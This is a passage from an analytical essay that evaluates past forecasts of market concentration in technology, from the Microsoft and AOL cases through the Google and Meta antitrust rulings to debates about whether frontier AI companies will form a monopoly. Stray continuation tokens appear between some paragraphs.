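| Phones | Apple and Google divided the market, and Microsoft gave up | Too dismissive of Linux, which Google's Android uses | Partly right about Linux, but on a different kind of machine |

Fisher did better on the market at the centre of the case. His browser forecast was also more accurate than Microsoft's February 1998 projection of a 65 per cent share by June 2001. Internet Explorer's later decline is harder to count against him because his forecast assumed no intervention. The settlement was already in force in 2004, when Mozilla released Firefox, the first browser to take back a large share. But Fisher had also testified that the harm would not disappear merely because Microsoft stopped the conduct, and in browsers the harm largely disappeared after the conduct stopped.

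Schmalensee was right that a leading software company could quickly lose its importance, but this is a vaguer claim than that Windows faced effective competition in 1999. Programs that run in a browser eventually became common, as Gates had feared. Yet Windows still ran on about 90 per cent of desktops years after Google began offering e-mail and documents over the web. Netscape may therefore have been less dangerous to Windows in the 1990s than both Microsoft and the government believed.

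People still disagree about whether the case made room for Google. Tim Wu, who thinks antitrust pressure restrained IBM in the 1980s, makes a similar argument about Microsoft. In the early 2000s most people reached Google through Internet Explorer, so Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine, and fear of another lawsuit may have stopped it. Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him, and that without it people would be using Windows phones instead of Android. But he had an obvious reason to blame the lawsuit for his company's loss.

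The evidence on search mostly suggests otherwise. Microsoft relied on other companies' search results until it launched its own engine in 2005, when Google was already well ahead. In 2006 Google complained that a new version of Internet Explorer favoured Microsoft's engine. The Justice Department declined to act because users could easily change the setting, and Google kept growing. The case probably made Microsoft more careful with competitors, but Google's better results and Microsoft's late start are enough to explain most of Google's lead.

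### The FCC's forecast of instant messaging

AOL had interests on both sides of the browser dispute. It agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998, during the trial, but kept Internet Explorer as its default browser. In January 2000 it announced a merger with Time Warner, which owned cable systems, magazines, film studios and CNN. The FCC had to approve the transfer of Time Warner's licences, and its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001) focused partly on instant messaging.

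Each messaging company kept a database of its users' names and whether they were online. AOL's was larger than all the others combined, and AOL blocked competitors that tried to connect to it. The FCC reasoned that companies of similar size would want to connect their networks, because each would give its users more people to talk to. A company far larger than the rest would gain by refusing, because its own users would lose a few contacts while its competitors' users would lose most of theirs and start to switch. The leader would keep growing until it controlled the market, a process economists call tipping.

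In a footnote, the FCC suggested that if N is a company's market share, its strength may be closer to N² in one-to-one messaging and to 2ᴺ in group chat. Under the first formula, a company with three times a competitor's share has nine times its strength. Under the second, each extra percentage point doubles a company's strength, which would make almost any lead decisive. Both formulas give the same weight to connections with strangers as to connections with friends, but most people used instant messaging to talk to a short list of friends.

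The FCC then extended the argument to services that barely existed, such as video calls and shared video clips. AOL could launch them with the database it had built for text. The merger would give AOL cable systems serving about 13 million households, the high-speed internet provider Road Runner, and Time Warner's films and news. AOL could also slow competitors' video on those cable lines. The FCC concluded that the merged company might reach "unassailable dominance" in advanced messaging.

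AOL replied that Microsoft and Yahoo were growing, and that people could use several services at once. The FCC answered that using several was inconvenient, and that millions of people did it only because AOL would not connect to the others. It also doubted that Microsoft would catch up, because the company had not always managed to use its control of Windows to dominate other applications. Seven months earlier, Jackson had ordered Microsoft's breakup, partly for using that control to dominate browsers. AOL predicted a market of three companies: itself, Microsoft and Yahoo. The FCC dismissed this outcome as unattractive, but that did not make it unlikely.

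### The condition and its removal

The FCC approved the merger in January 2001 with a conduct remedy. AOL Time Warner could not offer new messaging services with streaming video over its own high-speed lines until it met one of three tests. It could adopt an industry standard for connecting to other services, sign a contract with one significant competitor and two more within 180 days, or prove that circumstances had changed. If it relied on market shares as proof, it had to show at least four consecutive months without dominance. The condition would expire after five years. CBS News reported that competitors including Microsoft and AT&T had wanted AOL to open its existing text service as well, while two of the five commissioners opposed any conditions.

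The FCC defended acting early by saying the condition would do little harm if advanced messaging turned out to be unimportant. It also expected that if Microsoft and Yahoo became effective challengers, AOL would want to connect to them and the condition would not matter. That forecast was wrong. By early 2003 both companies were well established but had not even connected to each other.

AOL Time Warner asked the FCC to lift the condition in April 2003. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) used estimates from comScore Media Metrix, a firm that measures internet use. AOL's share had been 75.3 per cent in March 2000 and 61.5 per cent that December. From November 2002 to February 2003 it averaged 58.5 per cent, with Microsoft at 22.2 and Yahoo at 19.3. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the three was therefore

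58.5² + 22.2² + 19.3² ≈ 4,288,

which is still very concentrated. But if the market had been tipping, AOL's share should have risen as the market grew, and it had fallen. On the 2ᴺ formula, AOL should have been more than 80 billion times as strong as Microsoft in group chat.

The FCC's commissioners voted three to two to remove the condition. The majority treated customers' use of several services as evidence that they were not locked in, an argument the FCC had rejected in 2001. Michael Powell, who had opposed the condition before becoming chairman, argued in *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* that it had kept AOL from competing while Microsoft and Yahoo introduced video chat. The two dissenters replied that AOL was still larger than its competitors combined and that its share had hardly moved since the merger.

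The dissenters had a point about the timing. Most of AOL's decline happened during 2000, before the FCC adopted its order, so the later figures suggested that the original forecast had been doubtful, not that circumstances had changed dramatically. The condition did not apply to ordinary text messages, so the text market was a fairly clean test of the tipping theory, and the theory failed. The prediction about video never got a clean test because the FCC had barred AOL from offering the service, though AOL did not dominate video after 2003 either. Time Warner separated from AOL in 2009, and AOL's main messaging service closed in 2017.

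### What the internal documents revealed

Both economists could explain the same Microsoft e-mails, so the documents did not settle their disagreement. Schmalensee asked why a monopolist would be so frightened of Netscape, and concluded that Microsoft was "extremely insecure about its leadership in operating systems", as The Register (1999) reported from the trial. Fisher thought Microsoft was frightened because it had a monopoly to lose. The e-mails proved that the executives were worried, but did not prove that they had judged the danger correctly.

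The documents were more useful for forecasting how products already on sale would do. Microsoft's research found that 80 per cent of people who did not use Internet Explorer had no plans to switch to it, and that almost 60 per cent of internet users had never downloaded any software. Anyone who knew this and the terms of the contracts with manufacturers and AOL could see that Netscape would struggle to reach new users. Fisher used such evidence to make a good forecast for the next few years.

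The companies' own documents were much less useful for identifying later competitors, because companies mostly write about competitors they already have. Google was incorporated in September 1998, six weeks before the Microsoft trial began. In 2001 the FCC considered whether a new technology might overtake AOL's messaging service and found no evidence of one. Skype, which became one of the most popular services for internet calls and later video, released its first public version in August 2003, nine days after the FCC published its decision to lift the condition on AOL's messaging service.

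## The decentralised internet and the platform companies, 1987 to 2026

While the economists and officials who judged Microsoft and AOL overlooked particular newcomers, other forecasters of the period expected so many newcomers that large companies would lose much of their power. They thought cheap computer networks would favour small firms over large ones and let buyers deal directly with sellers. The networks spread much as these forecasters expected. But by the 2010s a handful of platform companies, which connect groups such as buyers and sellers and charge at least one of them, ran much of the searching, shopping and socialising that people did online.

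### The electronic markets hypothesis

The academic version of this forecast came from MIT. Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986) summarised their argument in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* and published it in full the following year. A company that needs a part or a service can choose among many sellers in a market, or it can use what they called a hierarchy, in which managers direct a single supplier that usually belongs to the same company.

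Markets generally have lower production costs, because a supplier with many customers can share its equipment among them. But they have higher coordination costs, because the buyer has to find sellers, compare them and guard against dishonest ones. Coordination costs are highest when a supplier tailors the product to one buyer, or when the product is hard to describe.

Information technology makes coordination cheaper. Both arrangements benefit, but markets benefit more because they need more coordination. Suppose that production costs P₁ through a market and P₂ inside the company, that the two arrangements need K₁ and K₂ units of coordination, and that each unit costs c. The market is cheaper when

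P₁ + cK₁ < P₂ + cK₂, or c < (P₂ − P₁)/(K₁ − K₂).

If a part costs $80 to produce through the market and $100 in-house, and needs 50 units of coordination through the market and 10 in-house, the two options cost the same at a threshold of 50 cents per unit of coordination ($20/40). At $1 a unit, the part costs $130 in total through the market and $110 in-house, so the company makes it. At 25 cents, the totals are $92.50 through the market and $102.50 in-house, so the company buys it from outside.

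Malone and colleagues thought technology would also reduce the two obstacles to using markets. Flexible manufacturing would make it cheaper to customise products, and electronic connections would make it easier to exchange complicated descriptions. They therefore expected an overall shift from hierarchies, in which large firms make decisions internally, towards markets, and called this their most surprising prediction. They expected hierarchies to survive for products that were both customised and complex.

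Malone and colleagues also forecast how electronic markets would develop, using airlines as their model. United gave travel agents a reservation system that could book only United flights. American's system showed every airline's flights but listed its own first, and United copied it. Competitors and the airlines' regulator then forced both companies to remove the bias, but both kept earning fees from the other airlines. Malone and colleagues expected the same sequence in many industries, and thought buyers would eventually need artificial intelligence to choose from the long lists of products.

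The technical predictions were accurate. Online ordering, price comparison and product recommendation software all became routine. The prediction about firms is harder to judge. In 1994 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, working with Malone and two others, found that American industries that invested more in computers tended to have smaller firms two or three years later. But in 2020 David Autor and colleagues found that since the early 1980s sales had become more concentrated in the largest firms across the main sectors of the American economy.

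Both findings can be true. Apple pays other companies to assemble its phones, as the hypothesis would suggest, and is still one of the largest companies in the world. The hypothesis was about vertical integration, not how many companies would own the marketplaces. The airline example might have served as a warning, because two of the largest airlines owned the two leading systems.

Amazon followed the predicted path closely. It began as a shop, let other companies sell on its site in 2000, and now earns large fees from these outside sellers, who account for about 60 per cent of the items it sells. But the prediction that competition and law would remove bias has been less accurate. In airlines, a regulator had to step in to remove it. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above competitors' in search results, and in 2023 the FTC accused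 Amazon of filling its results with advertisements and favouring its own products.

### Negroponte and Gates on middlemen

By 1995 popular writers had turned the argument into a prediction that middlemen would disappear, which people called disintermediation. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, made a bold version of this prediction in *Being Digital*. Elon University's archive of early internet predictions quotes his forecast that media barons would soon be "grasping to hold onto their centralized empires". He expected technology and human nature to do more for plurality than any law, but added that the FCC should find a replacement for its media ownership rules in case he was wrong.

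Negroponte supported the claim with some arithmetic, which Elon University also reproduces. He imagined John Markoff, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, selling 100 stories a year directly to one in every two hundred internet users, and estimated that Markoff would earn $1 million. At five cents a story, this would take an internet population of 40 million:

100 × $0.05 × 40,000,000/200 = $1,000,000.

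Negroponte concluded that once a writer was established, a distributor would add less and less value. He thought the novelist Michael Crichton could make far more by selling his next book himself than through his publisher.

Distributors now take a smaller share from some established authors, as Negroponte expected, but a few companies serve a very large number of authors. In 2022 the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson raised more than $41 million from readers for four books through Kickstarter, a website that keeps 5 per cent of what its users raise. Journalists who sell newsletters to their readers often use Substack, which keeps 10 per cent, and many self-published novelists depend on Amazon.

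Bill Gates published *The Road Ahead* in November 1995, while running Microsoft. He predicted "friction-free capitalism", in which shoppers would compare the world's goods on a screen and the network would act as a "universal middleman". Often the only people involved in a sale would be the buyer and the seller. He paid much less attention to who would own this middleman. This is odd, because elsewhere in the book he explained that VHS beat the rival Betamax video format because each new VHS owner encouraged shops to stock more VHS films, which attracted more owners. Microsoft had benefited from a similar process in operating systems.

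| Claim | Forecaster | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will choose suppliers through electronic markets | Malone and colleagues | Technology | Right |
| Companies will buy more from outside and make less themselves | Malone and colleagues | Structure | Partly right, but the largest firms also grew |
| Biased electronic markets will become unbiased | Malone and colleagues | Structure | Partly right, often only after regulators acted |
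| Media companies will sell personalised advertising and dearer versions without advertisements | Negroponte | Technology | Right |
| Americans will spend more time online than watching network television by 2005 | Negroponte | Technology | Right about the direction, but too early |
| Owning printing plants will stop giving publishers an advantage | Negroponte | Structure | Right |
| Centralised media empires will lose their hold | Negroponte | Structure | Right about many old empires, wrong about centralisation |
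| Shoppers will compare goods from around the world on a screen | Gates | Technology | Right |
| Buyers and sellers will often need no one between them | Gates | Structure | Mostly wrong |

Negroponte's forecasts about television show why it helps to separate the two kinds of claim. In May 2025, Americans spent more of their television time on streaming than on broadcast and cable combined for the first time, according to the ratings company Nielsen. Google's YouTube had the largest share of any streaming service. The old networks lost their audience to the internet, as Negroponte had predicted, but a large part of that audience went to one company. In another passage that Elon University quotes, he forecast "a likely cottage industry" of information and entertainment providers. That industry exists, with millions of people making videos at home, but most need YouTube or a similar company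 to reach viewers.

### Economists who expected concentration

Several economists were already explaining why networks might produce very large companies. Their central idea was increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes a product more attractive or cheaper, so that early leads grow. In a 1989 paper, W. Brian Arthur modelled buyers who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but all of them value a technology more when it has more users. Suppose a buyer's preference for B is worth d dollars to him, and each additional user adds r dollars to the value of a technology. He will still choose A if

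r(n_A − n_B) > d,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of users so far. If d is $10 and r is 10 cents, he switches once A leads by more than 100 users. From then on everyone chooses A, including those who would have preferred B. A few early buyers can produce that lead by chance, so the model predicts concentration without predicting the winner.

Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian applied this kind of reasoning to business in *Information Rules*, published in late 1998. They expected the information economy to consist largely of "temporary monopolies", each dominant until a newcomer with better technology displaced it. They were right about the monopolies, but several lasted much longer than they suggested. Google, where Varian later became chief economist, was founded the same year and has led search for more than two decades.

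In *The Future of the Mass Audience*, Neuman (1991) similarly expected new media to break up the mass audience only modestly, because most people put little effort into using media and large producers have lower costs. He was right that cheap channels would not spread attention evenly. But he also expected the national media to remain strong, and they lost much of their advertising to Google and Facebook.

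These economists were more accurate about industry structure than Negroponte and Gates, but they made safer predictions. They mostly explained why some market would have a dominant company, without saying which market, which company or when. A reader in 1998 could have used their work to predict that one company would dominate online search or social networking, but would have had no reason to pick Google.

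### How cheap distribution produced large intermediaries

Before the internet, the cost of distribution protected many small companies. A newspaper in Ohio did not compete with one in Oregon, because neither could afford to deliver papers that far. Once delivery cost almost nothing, one service could supply everybody. Anyone could also publish, so readers and shoppers faced far more material than they could examine. The company that helped them choose became more valuable than most of those that supplied the material.

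Several advantages then helped the leading intermediaries stay ahead. The most obvious was network effects, since people joined the social network their friends used, and sellers went where the buyers were. Data had a similar effect, because a search engine improves its results by observing which links people click. The trial judge in the search case found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its competitors combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. More data on users also made personalised advertising more profitable. Negroponte had correctly predicted this kind of advertising, but it contributed to the failure of his forecast about industry structure.

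Google also paid other companies to make it the default search engine on their products, spending $26.3 billion in 2021. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) describes how Google shared advertising revenue with browser makers and phone manufacturers on condition that they made it their exclusive default. Users could change the setting, but most did not. About half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. A better search engine might therefore have struggled to reach enough users to collect the data it needed.

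The platform companies bought possible competitors and neighbouring businesses. Google bought YouTube in 2006 and DoubleClick, an advertising technology company, in 2008. Facebook, now called Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Regulators must forecast industry structure when they review a merger, and two of these forecasts look poor in hindsight. In December 2007 the FTC voted four to one to let Google buy DoubleClick, partly because it expected Microsoft, Yahoo and others to compete strongly in the business. A court later found that Google had monopolised two markets with products that grew out of the purchase. The FTC also let Facebook buy Instagram without conditions, then sued eight years later to undo the deal.

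### The Google search case

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over its default contracts. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results. The government then asked him to make Google sell Chrome, the most widely used web browser, and stop paying for default placement.

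Android Authority's *What are the odds Google will end up having to actually sell* (2024) reported on 21 November 2024, the day after the government formally asked for the sale, that traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of one at about 30 per cent. *Google forced to sell Chrome* sets out the terms of the Polymarket question, which would resolve as yes only if Google announced a sale, or a court required one, by 31 May 2025. Mehta had scheduled the remedies hearing for April and said he planned to rule by August. Even a trader certain that he would order a sale should have thought it unlikely that he would do so before the deadline, so the 30 per cent figure was hard to defend.

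About 1,100 people traded roughly $360,000 on whether Google would be forced to sell Chrome. Orrery's *Google forced to sell Chrome*, an archived record of the market, shows that it resolved as no. The market's terms would have counted an order to sell even if an appeals court later overturned it, so the price was not a forecast of whether Google would ever lose Chrome, though some traders had probably treated the question that way.

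Mehta's remedy, announced on 2 September 2025, let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement, but banned exclusive contracts and required Google to share some search data with competitors. He thought the government had overreached in asking for the sale of Chrome, because Google had not used the browser to impose the illegal restrictions. In the 2001 Microsoft decision, the court had already called for stronger evidence of a causal link before a company was broken up. In 2020, a lawyer who compared that decision with the government's complaint would have had good reason to doubt that a court would order a sale.

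Mehta's other main reason, the emergence of generative AI, was much harder to foresee. He said it had changed the course of the case, as the Law Society of Ireland's *US court won't force Google to sell Chrome* (2025) reported. The government had sued two years before the release of ChatGPT, when Google's most visible competitor was Microsoft's Bing. By 2025 people were asking AI systems questions they would once have typed into Google, and investors were giving AI companies enough money to challenge it. Mehta was cautious about relying on his own forecast, writing that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte".

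Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained about 9 per cent in value the following day, so investors had evidently feared something worse. They may have worried more about losing the default contracts than losing Chrome, so we cannot infer from the rise how likely they had considered a sale.

It is too early to say whether Mehta was right about AI. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, argues in its *Amicus Brief* that Google is using default payments and its search index to entrench itself in generative AI, the market he hoped would limit its power. The group wants the appeals court to have him reconsider whether to make Google sell Chrome. By September 2026 Alphabet's shares had risen 45 per cent since his decision, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). But they may have risen because investors expect Google to do well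 in AI, which would not show that it faces little competition there.

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, argued on Google's behalf that people use its search engine because they want to. The government and the states followed on 3 February with a cross-appeal that concentrates on payments for default placement. They said Mehta had never determined whether a ban was needed, in a statement reproduced in MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Their final brief, the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), is dated 21 October. The two sides have jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For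 Search Appeal*.

### The Google advertising technology case

In January 2023 the Justice Department and several states sued Google separately over the advertising it places on other companies' websites. A news site uses a program called a publisher ad server to decide which advertisement will fill each space. An ad exchange runs an auction for the space while the page loads. Google owned the leading ad server and the leading ad exchange, and on 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together.

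The government asked her to make Google sell the exchange, AdX. She refused on 2 September 2026, exactly a year after Mehta's decision on Chrome. In her full opinion, which the court unsealed two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She said that AI had so far changed advertising technology less than search, but that it could disrupt the business before a long effort to break it up was complete. Google had also argued that its products were too closely integrated to separate. It estimates that the technology behind the exchange handles 55 million requests a second.

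Brinkema ordered a conduct remedy instead. Google must make its ad server and its exchange, AdX, work with Prebid, free software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. AdX must also submit bids to competing ad servers, and Google must share more data about its auctions. The US Department of Justice called this a victory in *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026), while Google said it was very pleased to have avoided a breakup.

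Good Judgment Open's *In US v. Google LLC, will the US trial court order* (2025) was a public forecasting question on whether the court would order a sale or reorganisation of Google's advertising business before 30 May 2026. Brinkema did not rule until three months after that date. The question had the same weakness as the one about Chrome, because the answer would have been no even if she had ordered a sale in September. Anyone who scores forecasts on such questions needs to separate mistakes about the ruling from mistakes about its timing.

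Google has appealed this ruling too, and as of 16 September the Justice Department was still considering its options. Publishers are seeking damages, and Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they have asked a New York judge not to postpone their trial while the appeal continues.

### The FTC's case against Meta

The FTC lost its case against Meta before the court considered a remedy. It had sued in December 2020 to make the company sell Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that Facebook had bought them to eliminate potential competitors. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking services", meaning apps that people mainly use to keep up with friends and family. In that market, Meta's main competitor was Snapchat.

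On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, and that the agency had not done so. He included TikTok and YouTube in the market, partly because people who could not use Facebook or Instagram turned to them first. Adding TikTok alone was enough to defeat the FTC's claim. Facebook and Instagram had changed by then, and mostly showed videos from strangers. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes a later brief in which Meta said that friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's.

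Boasberg's ruling shows how much a delay can matter. TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram, but by the 2025 trial it was one of the main reasons for rejecting the FTC's definition of the market. The ruling does not show that the FTC was right to let the purchases through, or that Facebook lacked a monopoly in 2014, because Boasberg did not have to decide either point. The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it again urged the appeals court to reinstate the case, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported.

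| Case | Ruling on liability | Decision on ownership | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Google illegally maintained monopolies (August 2024) | Google keeps Chrome (September 2025) | Both sides' appeals are pending |
| Google advertising technology | Google illegally monopolised two markets (April 2025) | Google keeps AdX (September 2026) | Google has appealed |
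| Meta | The FTC did not prove a current monopoly (November 2025) | Meta keeps Instagram and WhatsApp | The FTC's appeal is pending |

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts these cases as three failures in three attempts to break up major technology companies. The count is correct so far, but it combines one loss on liability with two refusals to order a structural remedy, and appeals courts could still send any of the cases back. The government has yet to try its monopolization cases against Amazon and Apple.

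## Forecasts of concentration among frontier AI companies, 2015 to 2026

In 2025 Judge Mehta let Google keep Chrome, partly because AI companies had begun to challenge Google in search. Ten years earlier, the founders of OpenAI, the best known of those companies, had feared that Google would control AI itself. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit laboratory.

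### The OpenAI founders and Google

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' private messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. The founders worried most about DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 per cent. Besides making this technology forecast, he worried about ownership, writing that if DeepMind won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news.

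In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they shared his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Brockman and Sutskever had the same concern about Musk, who was asking for initial control of a for-profit company OpenAI was considering creating.

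The clearest forecasts of industry structure came in 2018. On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford and other top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk then told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without dramatic action.

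That evening, Karpathy explained why. He thought progress depended mainly on computing power. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $20 billion a year, so it could easily afford more. Competitors could copy any published algorithm almost immediately, so OpenAI's open research might help Google. Tesla was the only other source of enough money he could see within a decade, if it managed to sell self-driving cars. Musk agreed. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year.

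Musk's forecast of zero applied only if OpenAI's resources did not change, and they did. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had put in close to $14 billion by late 2024. These events therefore don't show that the forecast was wrong. Musk was right about how much money OpenAI needed, but he and Karpathy were wrong that it could come only from Tesla.

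Karpathy was also right about computing power. He had expected Google to copy OpenAI, but copying helped OpenAI at least as much. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

These emails are not neutral evidence of what people expected at the time. Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, which gave him a reason to sound pessimistic, and OpenAI chose which messages to publish in 2024. By then he was warning about a monopoly by OpenAI and Microsoft instead. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a filing in which his lawyers accused the two companies of using his donations to build a "for-profit monopoly" targeting xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023.

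### Anthropic's pitch to investors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported, based on company documents, that Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic also told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

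Anthropic's use of "anyone" is ambiguous. If it meant only newcomers, Anthropic was predicting a small, closed group of leaders. If it also included rivals such as OpenAI, Anthropic was predicting that whoever led in 2026 would keep the lead. The forecast is about the years after 2026, so it is too early to score either version properly.

The evidence so far better fits the forecast of a closed group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models of late 2026, and all three were already at or near the front in 2025. The last newcomer to reach the top few was xAI, founded in March 2023, a month before TechCrunch's article. None of the leaders has moved far ahead of the others. Anthropic was seeking investment at the time of the article, and investors are more likely to fund a company if they think newcomers will soon be unable to compete with it.

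VentureBeat's article includes a more testable forecast from an internal email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive. He wrote that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". OpenAI was first with a popular chatbot and is still one of the two largest AI developers, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue in the spring of 2026.

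### The "no moat" memo

A month after Anthropic's pitch became public, a Google engineer's memo appeared that predicted nearly the opposite. Fortune (2023) identified him as Luke Sernau and reported that he had circulated the memo inside Google in early April. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome, and that free models would overtake both.

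After Meta's language model, LLaMA, leaked in March 2023, he had watched volunteers get it running on phones and laptops within weeks and adapt it to new tasks for about $100. They used a technique called low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and changing a table with d rows and d columns normally means adjusting d² numbers. Low-rank adaptation instead expresses the change as the product of two thin tables, which together have only 2dr numbers, where r is small. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million.

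Sernau also cited a test of Koala, a small model from Berkeley that cost $100 to train. Users preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference in more than half of comparisons, but this figure counts every tie in Koala's favour. Most of the low costs he quoted were for adapting a model that Meta had already paid to train, often using ChatGPT's answers as examples. Such methods can keep a cheap model close behind an expensive one, but it is harder to see how they would make it better than the expensive one.

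Sernau was right that technical leads would be short and that free models would become good enough for much work. He was wrong that very large models were slowing Google down, since the leading companies kept building larger models, which kept improving. He predicted that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its stance. OpenAI released two models for anyone to download in August 2025, but it kept its best ones closed and its sales kept growing. He also wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. Growing sales do not disprove this, because customers evidently did not find the free models comparable for the work they were paying for.

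His worst forecast was that Meta was the "one clear winner". The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from Chinese companies. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A free model seven months behind the frontier is a serious competitor for customers who don't need the latest capabilities, but it may not be one for customers who do.

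### The case for natural monopoly

The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek answered the memo in a 2023 working paper for the Brookings Institution, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable ones tended towards natural monopoly.

Their main argument was about costs. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question with it is cheap. If training costs F, each answer costs v, and the company sells q answers, the average cost of an answer is

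AC = F/q + v.

Suppose that training a model costs $100 million, roughly the figure given for OpenAI's GPT-4, and each answer costs one cent. A company that sells a billion answers then has an average cost of 11 cents per answer, compared with two cents for a company that sells ten billion. Ten companies that split a market of ten billion answers would therefore spend more than five times as much as a single company serving all of it.

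Vipra and Korinek added that a newcomer would struggle to get three scarce inputs. Nvidia and a few other companies controlled the supply of suitable chips. Large technology companies held most of the data that people produced online. Most of the few engineers who knew how to build the best models already worked for the leaders, so a newcomer had to pay extra to hire them. A general-purpose model could also serve many industries, which gave its owner an advantage over specialists.

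In September 2023 the market seemed to be heading toward concentration. Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader, with Google's best model close to GPT-4. But they hedged more than their abstract suggests. They expected "a single, or a small number of" leading producers, and intense competition among companies behind the frontier. They also thought that computing costs at the time would not deter newcomers for long, and that the real barrier would come with larger models.

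### The 2024 revision

The economists Korinek and Vipra softened their conclusion as the market changed. In a March 2024 version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, they replaced "natural monopoly" in the abstract with "a tendency towards concentration". *AI monopolies*, a summary on the website of the journal *Economic Policy*, still warned that one or two providers might come to control a significant part of the whole economy. By November, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra were describing "fierce competition", and sixteen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4.

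They relied on a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. It uses a formula from chess. If one model's score is Δ points higher than another's, the probability that people prefer its answer is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Google's scored 1,303. A 37-point gap means that people would prefer OpenAI's answer only about 55 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4, from twenty months earlier, scored 1,186, so OpenAI's newer model would beat it about 71 per cent of the time. OpenAI's improvement over those twenty months was larger than its lead over its competitors.

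Sales were much less evenly divided. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft had 30 per cent and Google had 7 per cent. Microsoft's products used OpenAI's models. Counting the two companies as one supplier instead of two raises their contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 39² + 30² = 2,421 to 69² = 4,761, which nearly doubles the index without any change in what customers bought.

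Korinek and Vipra thought the competition might not last. When products are nearly identical, companies undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, leaving nothing to pay for training it. Internet platforms had gone through a similar period of losses before most failed and the survivors raised their profits.

The number of companies that can survive depends on how fast training costs grow relative to the market. If customers together pay M a year more than it costs to serve them, and each company must spend F a year on training, the market can support at most M/F companies. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing for the largest training runs had grown about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, a market that stayed the same size would very quickly have had room for only one company. They wrote that it was unclear whether costs or expected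 profits would grow faster.

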